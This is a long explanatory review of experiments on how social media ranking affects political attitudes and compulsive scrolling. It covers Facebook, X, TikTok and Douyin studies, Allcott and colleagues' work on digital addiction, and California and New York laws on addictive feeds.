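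The researchers named eight attitudes in advance, including affective polarisation, how extreme people's ideology was and whether they believed false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. On a thermometer with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, 0.03 standard deviations is 0.6 degrees. The eighth estimate, for how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was an increase of 0.056 standard deviations, but it was less precise. The team also looked for effects within subgroups, such as people with extreme views or people who saw a lot of politics. None of the 272 estimates was statistically significant.

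Removing reshares from participants' feeds reduced their knowledge of the news, according to a summary of *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), though this may not apply to all users. Reshares had brought them a good deal of reliable news as well as misleading posts.

Facebook feeds contain little politics, which may partly explain the null results. In the chronological-feed experiment, political content made up 13.5% of what participants saw. If the posts that Nyhan and colleagues removed contained the same share, their participants missed about seven political posts a day, during an election that they could also follow on television and discuss with their families. Nyhan and colleagues also say that persuasion is difficult in general, and that for ethical reasons they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it. An increase might have had a larger effect.

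The same project has since published a more targeted test, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026). It reports that cutting content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effects either, even on people who had previously seen a lot of it. Most users saw little of this content before the cut.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

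After the election, while the experiments were still running, Facebook changed its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 of these emergency "break-glass" changes in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Guess and colleagues had not reported them. The comparison group therefore saw an unusual version of the ranked feed for part of the study.

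Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate the effect of the emergency measures. From election day until March 2021, the proportion of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower. Guess and colleagues had found that the proportion of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which the table gives as a 69% increase from ranked to chronological. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the measures could account for a considerable part of that difference, so it doesn't show that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

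Suppose the measures had cut untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment. Without them, the proportion in the ranked feed would have been about 78% of that in the chronological feed (59.1% ÷ 0.76), which is still 22% lower, instead of 41% lower. This is only a rough check, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the measures didn't cover the whole period.

Outsiders can't do much better, because Facebook hasn't published the full list of measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One lowered the rank of posts containing keywords about voter fraud, and Facebook withdrew it on 30 November. Others reduced the reach of posts in proportion to the estimated likelihood that they were hate speech, and Facebook withdrew those in early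 December. Facebook restored them all after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results, and said they had already warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but readers still needed to know that the ranking had changed partway through.

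The criticism weakens the findings about exposure more than those about attitudes. If the emergency measures hid an effect on attitudes, they probably did so by removing untrustworthy posts from the ranked feed. But Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed far more of these posts and found no change in attitudes. Their experiment took place during the same election, so it can't completely settle the matter.

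Critics also object to Meta's role. The company paid the research costs, and its own software classified users and sources as liberal or conservative. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that relying on a platform's classifications makes findings hard to replicate. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, deny that the academics gave Meta control over how they coded their variables. Under the agreement, Meta couldn't block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

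### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Nyhan and colleagues left open whether increasing like-minded content would have a larger effect. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about policy issues, and varied whether the recommendations were balanced or slanted to one side. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the recommendations influenced what participants watched but had little effect on their opinions.

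The researchers controlled the recommendations completely, which nobody outside YouTube can do on the real site, but they could observe only brief exposure. Someone could keep the same views after watching a few slanted videos in one sitting but change them after a year of similar videos.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Every participant in the Facebook experiment with chronological feeds had already been using a ranked feed, so the researchers could test the effect of turning ranking off but not of turning it on. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both, without X's involvement.

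X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In July 2023, researchers recruited US users through the survey company YouGov. At the start, 76% of them were using the ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so some people switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one and others switched the opposite way. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed all or most of the time.

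The table shows how people who switched differed from people who started with the same feed and kept it, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
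| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none of those in the second are. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the ranking off had an estimated effect of 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction. About three times as many people took part in that part of the study, and its estimate was precise enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 back in the other direction.

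Neither switch had a significant effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. People who turned the ranking on changed their views on some issues, but they didn't change sides or grow more hostile to their opponents. The shift in views seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

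### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. They used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The ranked feed had about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts than the chronological one. It also had 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists.

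People who turned the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists. A user might enjoy a post by an activist they had never heard of and follow the account. The activist's posts will still appear if the user later returns to the chronological feed. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had turned the ranking on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never left the chronological feed. The researchers had found no such difference before the study.

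People who turned the ranking off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. This may be because years of ranked feeds had already influenced their choices, so turning the ranking off didn't undo its effects. The same could be true of the Facebook experiments.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that attitudes changed. Only 2,387 people let the researchers see whom they followed, and only 599 supplied posts at the end of the study. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who turned the ranking on followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. That difference may be too small to explain the whole pattern. People may also simply keep an opinion after they stop seeing the posts that led them to it.

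The asymmetry could also come from differences between the people in the two halves of the study. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and more of them used X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Someone who deliberately avoids a ranked feed may react to it more strongly.

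The rightward direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023. The experiment took place after Elon Musk had bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. Computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi thinks the shift could be a by-product of promoting engaging posts, which happened to be conservative in that setting (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). If so, a platform where the most engaging activists were left-wing might move people to the left. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a deliberate preference for conservative posts, because it compared whole feeds and didn't examine why X ranked posts as it did.

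### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts by 43% but increased political content by 15%. If these changes push attitudes in different directions, their effects could cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) avoided this problem by changing the position of only one kind of post.

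In summer 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X completed the study. A browser extension intercepted each person's ranked feed, and a language model checked the political posts for eight features that earlier research had linked to threats to democracy. These features included hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. Before the intervention, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

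The extension left all feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which cut the number they saw by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%. Each experiment had a comparison group whose feed stayed the same.

The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, and those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. The effects didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Most participants hadn't noticed any change to their feed, so few are likely to have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted.

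In short surveys within the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and people shown more hostile posts reported similar increases. By the final survey, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on emotions. They also found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X.

This is good evidence that seeing hostile political posts makes people colder towards the other party, at least briefly. The size of the effect is much less certain. For the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably consistent with the data) runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Adding about 11 hostile posts a day had an effect of roughly the same size as moving 85 down in the feed, which is odd if each post counts equally. The added posts may have had more effect because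 they came from the user's own side, or the similarity may be due to chance.

### Do these results conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the same kinds of test are compared. The Facebook team found no effect on attitudes when it replaced a ranked feed with a chronological one, and neither did Gauthier and colleagues on X. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect only when people turned the ranking on, which the Facebook team didn't test.

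The results for affective polarisation are also more consistent than they first appear. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts, whereas switching to a chronological feed removes only the extra ones that ranking adds. In the 2023 Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking added about 3 percentage points to the share of hostile tweets. Piccardi and colleagues cut the share of hostile posts by nearly 10 points and changed ratings of the other party by 2.1 degrees. If the effect is proportional to the cut, a 3-point cut would change ratings by about 0.7 degrees, or 0.03 standard deviations assuming a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

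An effect of that size would be easy to miss in the study by Gauthier and colleagues, so Piccardi's result is compatible with finding no effect when people switch the whole ranking on or off. This calculation can't show that X's ranking increases affective polarisation by 0.7 degrees, because it combines two definitions of hostility and assumes that each post has the same effect.

The amount of politics in the feed may matter too, because changing how political posts are ranked affects less of a feed that contains few of them. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 32% of the posts participants saw were about politics or social issues, partly because the researchers excluded people whose feeds contained very little of either. The median US Facebook user in 2020 got only 6.9% of their content from political posts.

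Differences in experiment length are harder to interpret. A one-week experiment could understate effects that build up over time, or overstate effects that fade as people get used to the new feed. Piccardi and colleagues didn't survey people again weeks later. Stray and colleagues reranked feeds in several other ways for six months and reduced the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees, so a small effect can apparently last as long as the feed stays changed.

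### What these experiments can't measure

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of scattered individuals, so they miss any effect that reaches people through their friends. They also miss any effect ranking has on attitudes by changing what people choose to post, as Milli and colleagues point out about the Facebook study.

A platform could measure more of the full effect by changing the ranking for everyone in randomly chosen regions, so that users were mostly in the same group as their friends and local politicians. This would still miss some of the effect, because national figures would continue to write for the whole country.

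Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, estimates that the ranking changes tested in 2020 shifted affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise of 1.1 across the US over 40 years. However, the experiments were short, affected one person at a time, and took place after Facebook had already reduced partisan content. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham suggests that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times as large as the experiments measured. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6, a little over half of the national rise. He also says the results are consistent with social media having caused the whole rise.

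Cunningham doesn't think social media caused the rise in polarisation in the United States. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media arrived, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Partisan material also spreads through cable television and talk radio. These facts make social media an unlikely main cause, but they don't rule out a contribution, since politicians who learn to attack their opponents online can use the same attacks on television. Cunningham also points out that affective polarisation has risen less in other countries. This is harder to reconcile with ranking being the main cause, because people in many of those countries also use Facebook's ranked feed.

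## Compulsive scrolling: heavy use, habit, loss of control and addiction

A feed can take up more of someone's time than they intended, even if it doesn't change their politics. When Guess and colleagues moved Facebook users to a chronological feed, their time on the platform fell by about a fifth, so ranking affects how long people stay. Whether the extra time is a problem depends on whether they wanted to spend it. People often call all heavy scrolling "addiction", which hides that difference.

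### Heavy use, habit, lost control and addiction

Heavy use means spending a lot of time on an app, whatever the reason. A habit is something a person does automatically in response to a cue, such as opening Instagram whenever the kettle is on. *Media mastery and digital devices*, a study of students, separates this kind of automatic use from dependency. Someone with a self-control problem uses an app more than they would have chosen to in advance:

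excess use = actual use − use the person would have chosen beforehand

Addiction, as clinicians use the word, requires that a person has trouble controlling the behaviour and carries on despite lasting distress or damage to work, health or relationships. Use is compulsive when the user, on reflection, wants to stop or cut down but can't. Compulsive use may or may not do enough damage to count as addiction.

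Total time is a poor test of excess use or addiction, and *When time slows down* likewise warns that it isn't a reliable sign of addiction on its own. A retired man might watch three hours of railway videos on YouTube every evening, as he planned to, and enjoy them, sleep well and see his friends. He is a heavy user and probably has a habit, but he has no excess use and no addiction. A nurse might spend 20 minutes on TikTok each morning after resolving the night before not to, and miss her bus. All 20 minutes are excess use. If she loses her job over it, is miserable and still can't stop months later, a clinician might see signs of addiction, although she watches for a ninth as long as he does.

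The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, and the World Health Organization lists gaming disorder. Neither includes social media addiction, according to *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction*. Some people may still suffer from it, but there are no agreed criteria for diagnosing it. Researchers instead use questionnaires, many of them based on six signs proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: preoccupation, using the app to change one's mood, needing more of it over time, feeling bad without it, conflict with other people or activities, and relapse after cutting down.

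Economists define addiction more loosely, as a self-control problem combined with habit formation, where using something more today makes a person want it more tomorrow. Under that definition, the nurse may be addicted even if she never misses a bus. Much of the disagreement about how many people are addicted to social media comes from these different definitions.

### What might keep people scrolling

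In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive. The features at issue were infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, according to the law firm Schjødt's summary, *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*. Each could keep people on an app in a different way, and critics often cite the unpredictability of what comes next as another cause.

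The argument that unpredictable rewards keep people scrolling starts from slot machines. In laboratory studies, animals that get food after an unpredictable number of lever presses keep pressing for longer once the food stops than animals that got food every time. A feed works a little like that lever, because most posts are forgettable but any swipe might bring a very good one. If one video in five is good and it always comes fifth, a user who has just watched it knows that four dull ones follow and has an obvious moment to leave. If the same videos come in random order, the next video might be good at any point.

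Nobody has to design this unpredictability, because even TikTok's users engage with few of the videos recommended to them. But unpredictability can't be enough to hold people, because a completely random feed is even less predictable, and an experiment in India found that people leave it sooner. To test the effect of unpredictability properly, researchers would have to show two groups the same videos and vary only how predictable the good ones were.

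Infinite scroll and autoplay remove stopping points. A web page used to end with a link to the next page, and the reader had to decide whether to click it. Infinite scroll loads new posts before the reader reaches the end, and autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. People now have to decide to stop rather than decide to continue, which matters most when they are tired.

Notifications can start a visit that the user wasn't planning, although sending more of them eventually backfired for Facebook. Many people don't need a notification, because waking up is itself a cue to check their phone. In a 2020 survey of about 2,000 American smartphone users, over 70% said they often or always checked their phone immediately on waking.

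Personalised ranking trained on watch time or return visits favours posts that keep people watching or bring them back, whether or not they are glad of it. It can pick up a risky interest as quickly as a harmless one. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers used TikTok accounts to search for a topic and watch 25 videos about it. They then watched any on-topic videos in the For You feed and skipped the rest. On-topic videos made up 44.5% of the next 200 videos for both the cooking account and the sports betting account. That much betting content could be a serious problem for somebody trying to stop gambling.

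People also tend to use TikTok more over time. UW News (2024) reports that average daily use among people who donated their data rose from about 29 minutes on their first day to 50 minutes after 120 days. Better recommendations or a growing habit could explain the rise. People who tried TikTok and quit are also less likely to have donated data, so the figures may describe those who kept using it.

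### Is it the ranking or the interface?

TikTok combines personalised ranking with autoplay and endless scrolling, so comparing its users with other people can't separate the effects of these features. *Short-form video platforms drive mobile overuse* compared Americans who took up TikTok with others who took up Facebook or Instagram before those apps had their own short videos. TikTok raised total phone use by up to 17%, but its adopters had chosen the app themselves, and they got a new format, interface and ranking system all at once.

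*Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, by the economist Aarushi Kalra, provides the strongest test of ranking alone. Kalra worked with an Indian app similar to TikTok that has about 200 million users. The app replaced its ranking with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users and left the feed unchanged for another 6 million. Over a month, time on the app fell by 35%, or about five minutes a day among active Hindi-language users. The number of posts viewed fell by only 14%, from 247 to 212. If both figures describe the same people, they also spent about a quarter less time on each post.

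Personalisation therefore holds people's attention even when the interface stays the same. Holding attention isn't the same as compulsion, since most people would spend less time on an app if its videos were worse. The most affected users also said they spent more time on other platforms, so their total scrolling may have fallen by less than 35%.

Two smaller studies reduced the personalisation of people's TikTok feeds and asked how much control they felt they had. *What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 612 users in the European Union. Turning personalisation off significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 people used TikTok normally for a week and then used a less personalised feed for a week. In the second week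 they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and reported more self-regulation, but they also enjoyed it less. This study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from filling in a daily survey about TikTok, which could make people more careful.

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes a trial on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, in which researchers paid some participants to turn off personalisation for four weeks and others to give up the app completely. Afterwards, those who had turned off personalisation used Douyin less than the comparison group, thought worse of it and said they worked or studied more efficiently. Those who had given up the app returned to their usual level of use, and the break left them with poorer mental health.

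One explanation is that a month of dull videos shows people that the app isn't worth their time, which they wouldn't learn from a month away. Douyin having out-of-date information about returning users is unlikely to explain the difference, because that should have affected the quitters too. But in what appears to be the same trial, registered as *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), participants turned off personalisation by logging out. Logging out can also make it harder to comment or keep up with followed accounts, so the change in ranking may not explain the whole effect. A later trial plan, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025), proposed telling some of 1,200 users that switching personalisation off curbs overuse, to see whether they would switch it off and whether they would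 later switch it back on.

Improving an already personalised feed has much smaller effects than removing personalisation. On Kuaishou, the ranking system that Cai and colleagues trained on return times led people to open the app only 0.45% more often. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that about two months of improvements to Netflix's recommendations raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. It also cites an estimate that going back to the standard method of ten years ago would cut those days by 4%. Netflix isn't a social media feed, but both results suggest that most of personalisation's effect on use comes from matching people with roughly the right videos, and that each later refinement adds a little.

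### What happens when the videos stop playing themselves

To test the effect of the interface, researchers have to keep the ranking unchanged. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) did this with 20 people who logged in to their own TikTok accounts in a laboratory. A browser extension could make each video wait for a tap, or interrupt the feed after a set number of videos until the user chose to load more. Participants tried all four combinations of these features being on or off, for 4 to 12 minutes each. They then rated their sense of control and estimated how long they had been scrolling.

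| Version of TikTok | Sense of control (average score) | Overestimate of time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed | 4.56 | 4.5 minutes |
| Load more | 4.75 | 4.6 minutes |
| Tap to play | 5.25 | 3.3 minutes |
| Both | 5.20 | 3.1 minutes |

Replacing autoplay with a tap raised the sense of control by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect. The increase from "load more" alone was small and could have been due to chance. Participants overestimated how long they had been scrolling, even on the ordinary feed, whereas people are usually said to lose an hour without noticing. Monge Roffarello and De Luca suggest that dozens of unrelated videos may feel busy rather than absorbing. The study had 20 participants, all in their twenties, and a researcher decided when each session ended, so it can't show whether tapping would make anybody stop sooner at home.

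The closest evidence on stopping sooner is an experiment with 76 moderate or heavy Netflix viewers, described in UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, in which turning off autoplay reduced viewing time. The effect could be quite different on TikTok, because viewers there reach the end of a video every few seconds, while a film or television episode gives people a natural place to stop every half hour or more.

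Users themselves blame both the interface and the ranking. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues surveyed 120 Americans for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021). Autoplay and recommendations were the main features that made respondents feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. In design sessions with the researchers, people preferred more control when they had opened YouTube for a specific purpose.

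Interruptions may suit some people better than others. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds on 104 people scrolling four short-video platforms over a week: a pop-up, and a visual or touch-based nuisance that grew stronger for up to three and a half minutes. The pop-up worked best among highly impulsive people.

The evidence that ranking increases time on social media is stronger than the evidence for any one part of the interface, mainly because Kalra's experiment was so large. The effects of ranking and the interface may also depend on each other. Autoplay probably matters less when the next video is dull, and good recommendations may matter less when the viewer has to ask for each one. An experiment that varied recommendations and autoplay for the same users would measure how much each effect depends on the other.

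### Paying people to scroll less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, set out to estimate how much of people's scrolling they would rather not do, which the experiments above do not measure. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

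To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their usual use over three weeks. The group cut 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The reduction shrank but continued after the payments ended, because using less for a while had made it easier to keep using less. The group used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

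To measure self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. Participants weren't paid to use the limits, but 78% set ones that cut them off, and kept them until the final weeks. Someone who was already spending as long as they wanted on Instagram would have no reason to do this. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. A wish to please the researchers is a less convincing explanation for keeping limits for three months than for setting them at first.

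People also predicted their habits better than they acted on those predictions. The researchers announced the payments three weeks in advance, so anyone who took habit into account would have started cutting down straight away to make the paid weeks easier. Participants correctly predicted that the payments would have lasting effects, but their early reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicted for people who acted on that knowledge.

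The researchers then used the model to estimate what would happen if self-control problems disappeared for good. Use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. That is more than the 22 minutes from the time limits because excess use today creates more use later. A simplified calculation gives the idea. If temptation adds 22 minutes, and every extra minute in one period leads to 0.54 extra minutes in the next, the total builds up to

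22 ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 48 minutes

The 0.54 here was chosen to match the published result. The real model is more complicated, and its output depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade.

Individuals differ widely from this average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

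The 31% figure, often the most quoted result, does not measure how much use ranking causes. The experiment didn't change participants' feeds, and a chronological feed might have tempted them as well. The figure includes web browsing and excludes TikTok. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective than if participants had needed to find them in a settings menu. However, adjusting the sample to look more like the US population raised the estimate, and short videos have since spread to most large platforms. The figure could well be higher today, but confirming that would require a new experiment.

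### How many people are addicted?

Anderson and Wood (2025) asked a roughly representative sample of 380 American Instagram users whether they felt addicted, and assessed their symptoms. According to a press release (Nature Asia, *Psychology*, 2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5% agreed strongly. Only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction.

Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, so the true figure could easily be 1% or 4%, but the gap between 2% and 18% is too large to be chance. Anderson and Wood argue that most excessive use is habit and that people have learned to call it addiction. In three years of American news, they found 4,383 articles containing the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit". In a separate group of 824 users, they prompted some to think of their use as an addiction. Those users felt less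 in control of their use and blamed both themselves and Instagram more.

The news counts can't show that journalists caused anyone's belief, but the second study is a good reason to be careful with surveys. If the word "addiction" makes people feel less in control, a questionnaire that uses it repeatedly may partly create the feeling it is meant to measure. *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students* makes a similar point about its own interviews. One participant called herself addicted because she constantly worried about keeping her phone charged, but a clinician would probably not diagnose addiction on that basis.

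Other estimates are far higher than 2%. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* cites a figure of about 24% of social media users. In the 2020 American experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one of the moderate signs on the researchers' list, and 41% had at least one of the severe ones. Much of the difference may come from how many signs a researcher requires. Suppose six signs each affect 30% of users independently. About 88% of users would have at least one sign, 7% would have at least four, and fewer than one in a thousand would have all six. Real symptoms tend to occur together, so the numbers would be less extreme, but researchers could still get very different prevalences by changing the threshold.

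The 2% is a share of people and the 31% is a share of minutes, so these figures are also compatible. A person can waste half an hour a day against their own wishes without being ill. For most users, the evidence fits a self-control problem better than a clinical addiction. Sceptics are right to object when people treat the two as the same, but a problem can be common and harmful without being a disorder. The label also affects the remedy. Moving the app off the home screen removes a cue and might help someone with a habit, while someone who is seriously distressed may need treatment.

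### Does cutting down make people feel better?

Surveys often find that heavy users are more depressed or anxious, but unhappiness can also cause scrolling. *Instagram Addiction in Italian Young Adults* describes people who come to rely on the platform to manage stress or negative emotions, and notes that about a third of the studies in one review also reported benefits. In *That You Just Know You're Not Alone*, a study of people who run Instagram accounts about recovering from eating disorders, one participant said she used the app more when she was already feeling bad, as an escape. In such cases, taking away the app might remove a symptom, or even a comfort, without addressing the cause of the distress.

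Experiments that randomly assign people to cut down avoid this problem and have mostly found small benefits. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the people paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on overall well-being. The gains came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, with no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The estimated gain from time limits was 0.04 standard deviations and could have been due to chance.

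Earlier and later trials of quitting give similar results. The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues reports a benefit of 0.09 standard deviations from giving up Facebook for four weeks in a 2020 study, and about 0.05 from a further five weeks without Facebook or Instagram in a 2025 study. In the Douyin trial, however, quitting lowered mental health. An effect of 0.09 is roughly a quarter to two fifths of what the brief reports for psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy, which is modest but not trivial for something that costs nothing.

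These trials rely on self-reports from participants who know whether they have quit, so some who expect to feel better will say they do. Phone logs avoid part of this problem. A study described by the UW Foster School of Business used them to follow people before and after they took up TikTok, and found changes in screen time and sleep, largely among the heaviest users. However, logs don't measure how people feel, and the participants weren't randomly assigned to start using TikTok.

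A small average benefit can also include large benefits for a few people. If the entire average gain of 0.09 standard deviations had gone to the 13% of people with the most excess use, each would have gained about 0.7 standard deviations, more than most treatments achieve. That is an extreme case, but in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people who had scored higher on the addiction questions or had wanted to cut down did benefit more. Very few of these results cover teenagers. The 2020 experiment included nobody under 18. Its effects were similar for participants under 30, but a 14-year-old may have less self-control and more to lose by leaving.

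Quitting alone also has different effects from everyone quitting together. A student who deletes Instagram while her classmates stay on it stops wasting evenings there, but she also misses invitations. The 2026 brief describes research by Bursztyn and colleagues in which users valued social media when they considered only themselves, but its overall value became negative once the researchers included the harm to people who weren't on it. In an experiment that removes one person from a platform, the invitations that person loses count as a benefit of social media, even though they are lost partly because everyone else is still there.

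These problems have to be weighed against the benefits people get from the apps. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while a single platform may provide from $50 billion to more than $300 billion in value. Both figures rest on strong assumptions, but together they suggest that most people are glad to have these apps and that many overuse them.

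### What company documents can add

Companies could answer many of these questions, because they can switch a feature off for a million people and see what changes. Lawsuits and leaks have made some of their internal material public. TikTok's leaked 2021 document listed time spent and retention as goals, which shows what the company wanted but not whether users lost control. The newsletter 1440 quotes Meredith David, a researcher at Baylor University, as saying that TikTok acknowledges in its own materials that users can become "hooked" in less than half an hour. "Hooked" might mean that new users can't stop, or only that they are likely to open the app again the next day, which any app's marketing team would want to know.

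Documents like these are good evidence of what employees measured, believed or worried about, but weaker evidence of how many people a product harms. Lawyers suing a company choose the most embarrassing ones, and an engineer who calls a feature addictive in an email may be using the word loosely. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026, but it didn't measure how common compulsive use is. An internal experiment would be much better evidence than an email, particularly if the company had switched off autoplay for a random group and later asked them whether they regretted their time on the app.

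### Telling an addictive feature from an engaging one

Better videos and a harder-to-find exit can both raise watch time. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing such features by asking what people would choose in advance. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and engaging if they would still want it.

By that test, autoplay on TikTok is harder to judge than its critics assume. Tapping to play each video gave Monge Roffarello and De Luca's participants the most control, but they didn't like it. One said they opened TikTok "to let myself be carried along", and several preferred the version that paused now and then to ask whether they wanted more. But they tried each version for only a few minutes in a laboratory, so the study doesn't show which they would prefer late at night when they had to get up the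 next morning.

A fairer test would ask people in the morning which version they want that night, then let them change their minds at 11 p.m. Someone who picks autoplay both times probably likes it, but someone who picks the pauses every morning and turns them off every night has a self-control problem, and a short delay might be enough to help. Allcott and colleagues built delays of two, five or 20 minutes into some of their time limits, on the theory that temptation fades as people wait. People can immediately override most of the limits built into phones.

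## How courts and lawmakers define an addictive feed

Allcott and colleagues would call a feature addictive if people use it but would choose in advance not to have it. Courts and legislatures seldom apply that test. A legislature has to define an addictive feed clearly enough that a company can tell whether it runs one, and someone suing a company has to show that its carelessness or deception caused harm. Neither has to show that most users have lost control.

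### A definition based on data

California and New York both passed laws on addictive feeds in 2024. California's law, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), defines an addictive feed, roughly, as one that selects or orders other people's posts using information about the user or the user's device. Its exceptions include posts from accounts the user has asked to follow, as long as the platform doesn't use other information about the user to order them.

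California's law bars platforms from sending minors addictive feeds without a parent's verifiable consent (Stanciuc, 2026, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*). It also caps a minor's default feed at one hour a day, and by 2027 platforms must assess whether each user is a minor. New York's SAFE for Kids Act defines addictive feeds in nearly the same way and also requires parental consent, but it has no hourly cap.

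Neither definition includes the feed's effect on the user. Both cover a feed that shows a 15-year-old ten minutes of railway videos a day because the app has learned that she likes trains, but not a chronological feed that her brother scrolls through until two in the morning. They probably also cover a feed that ranks posts by users' survey answers about earlier posts, since those answers are information about the user.

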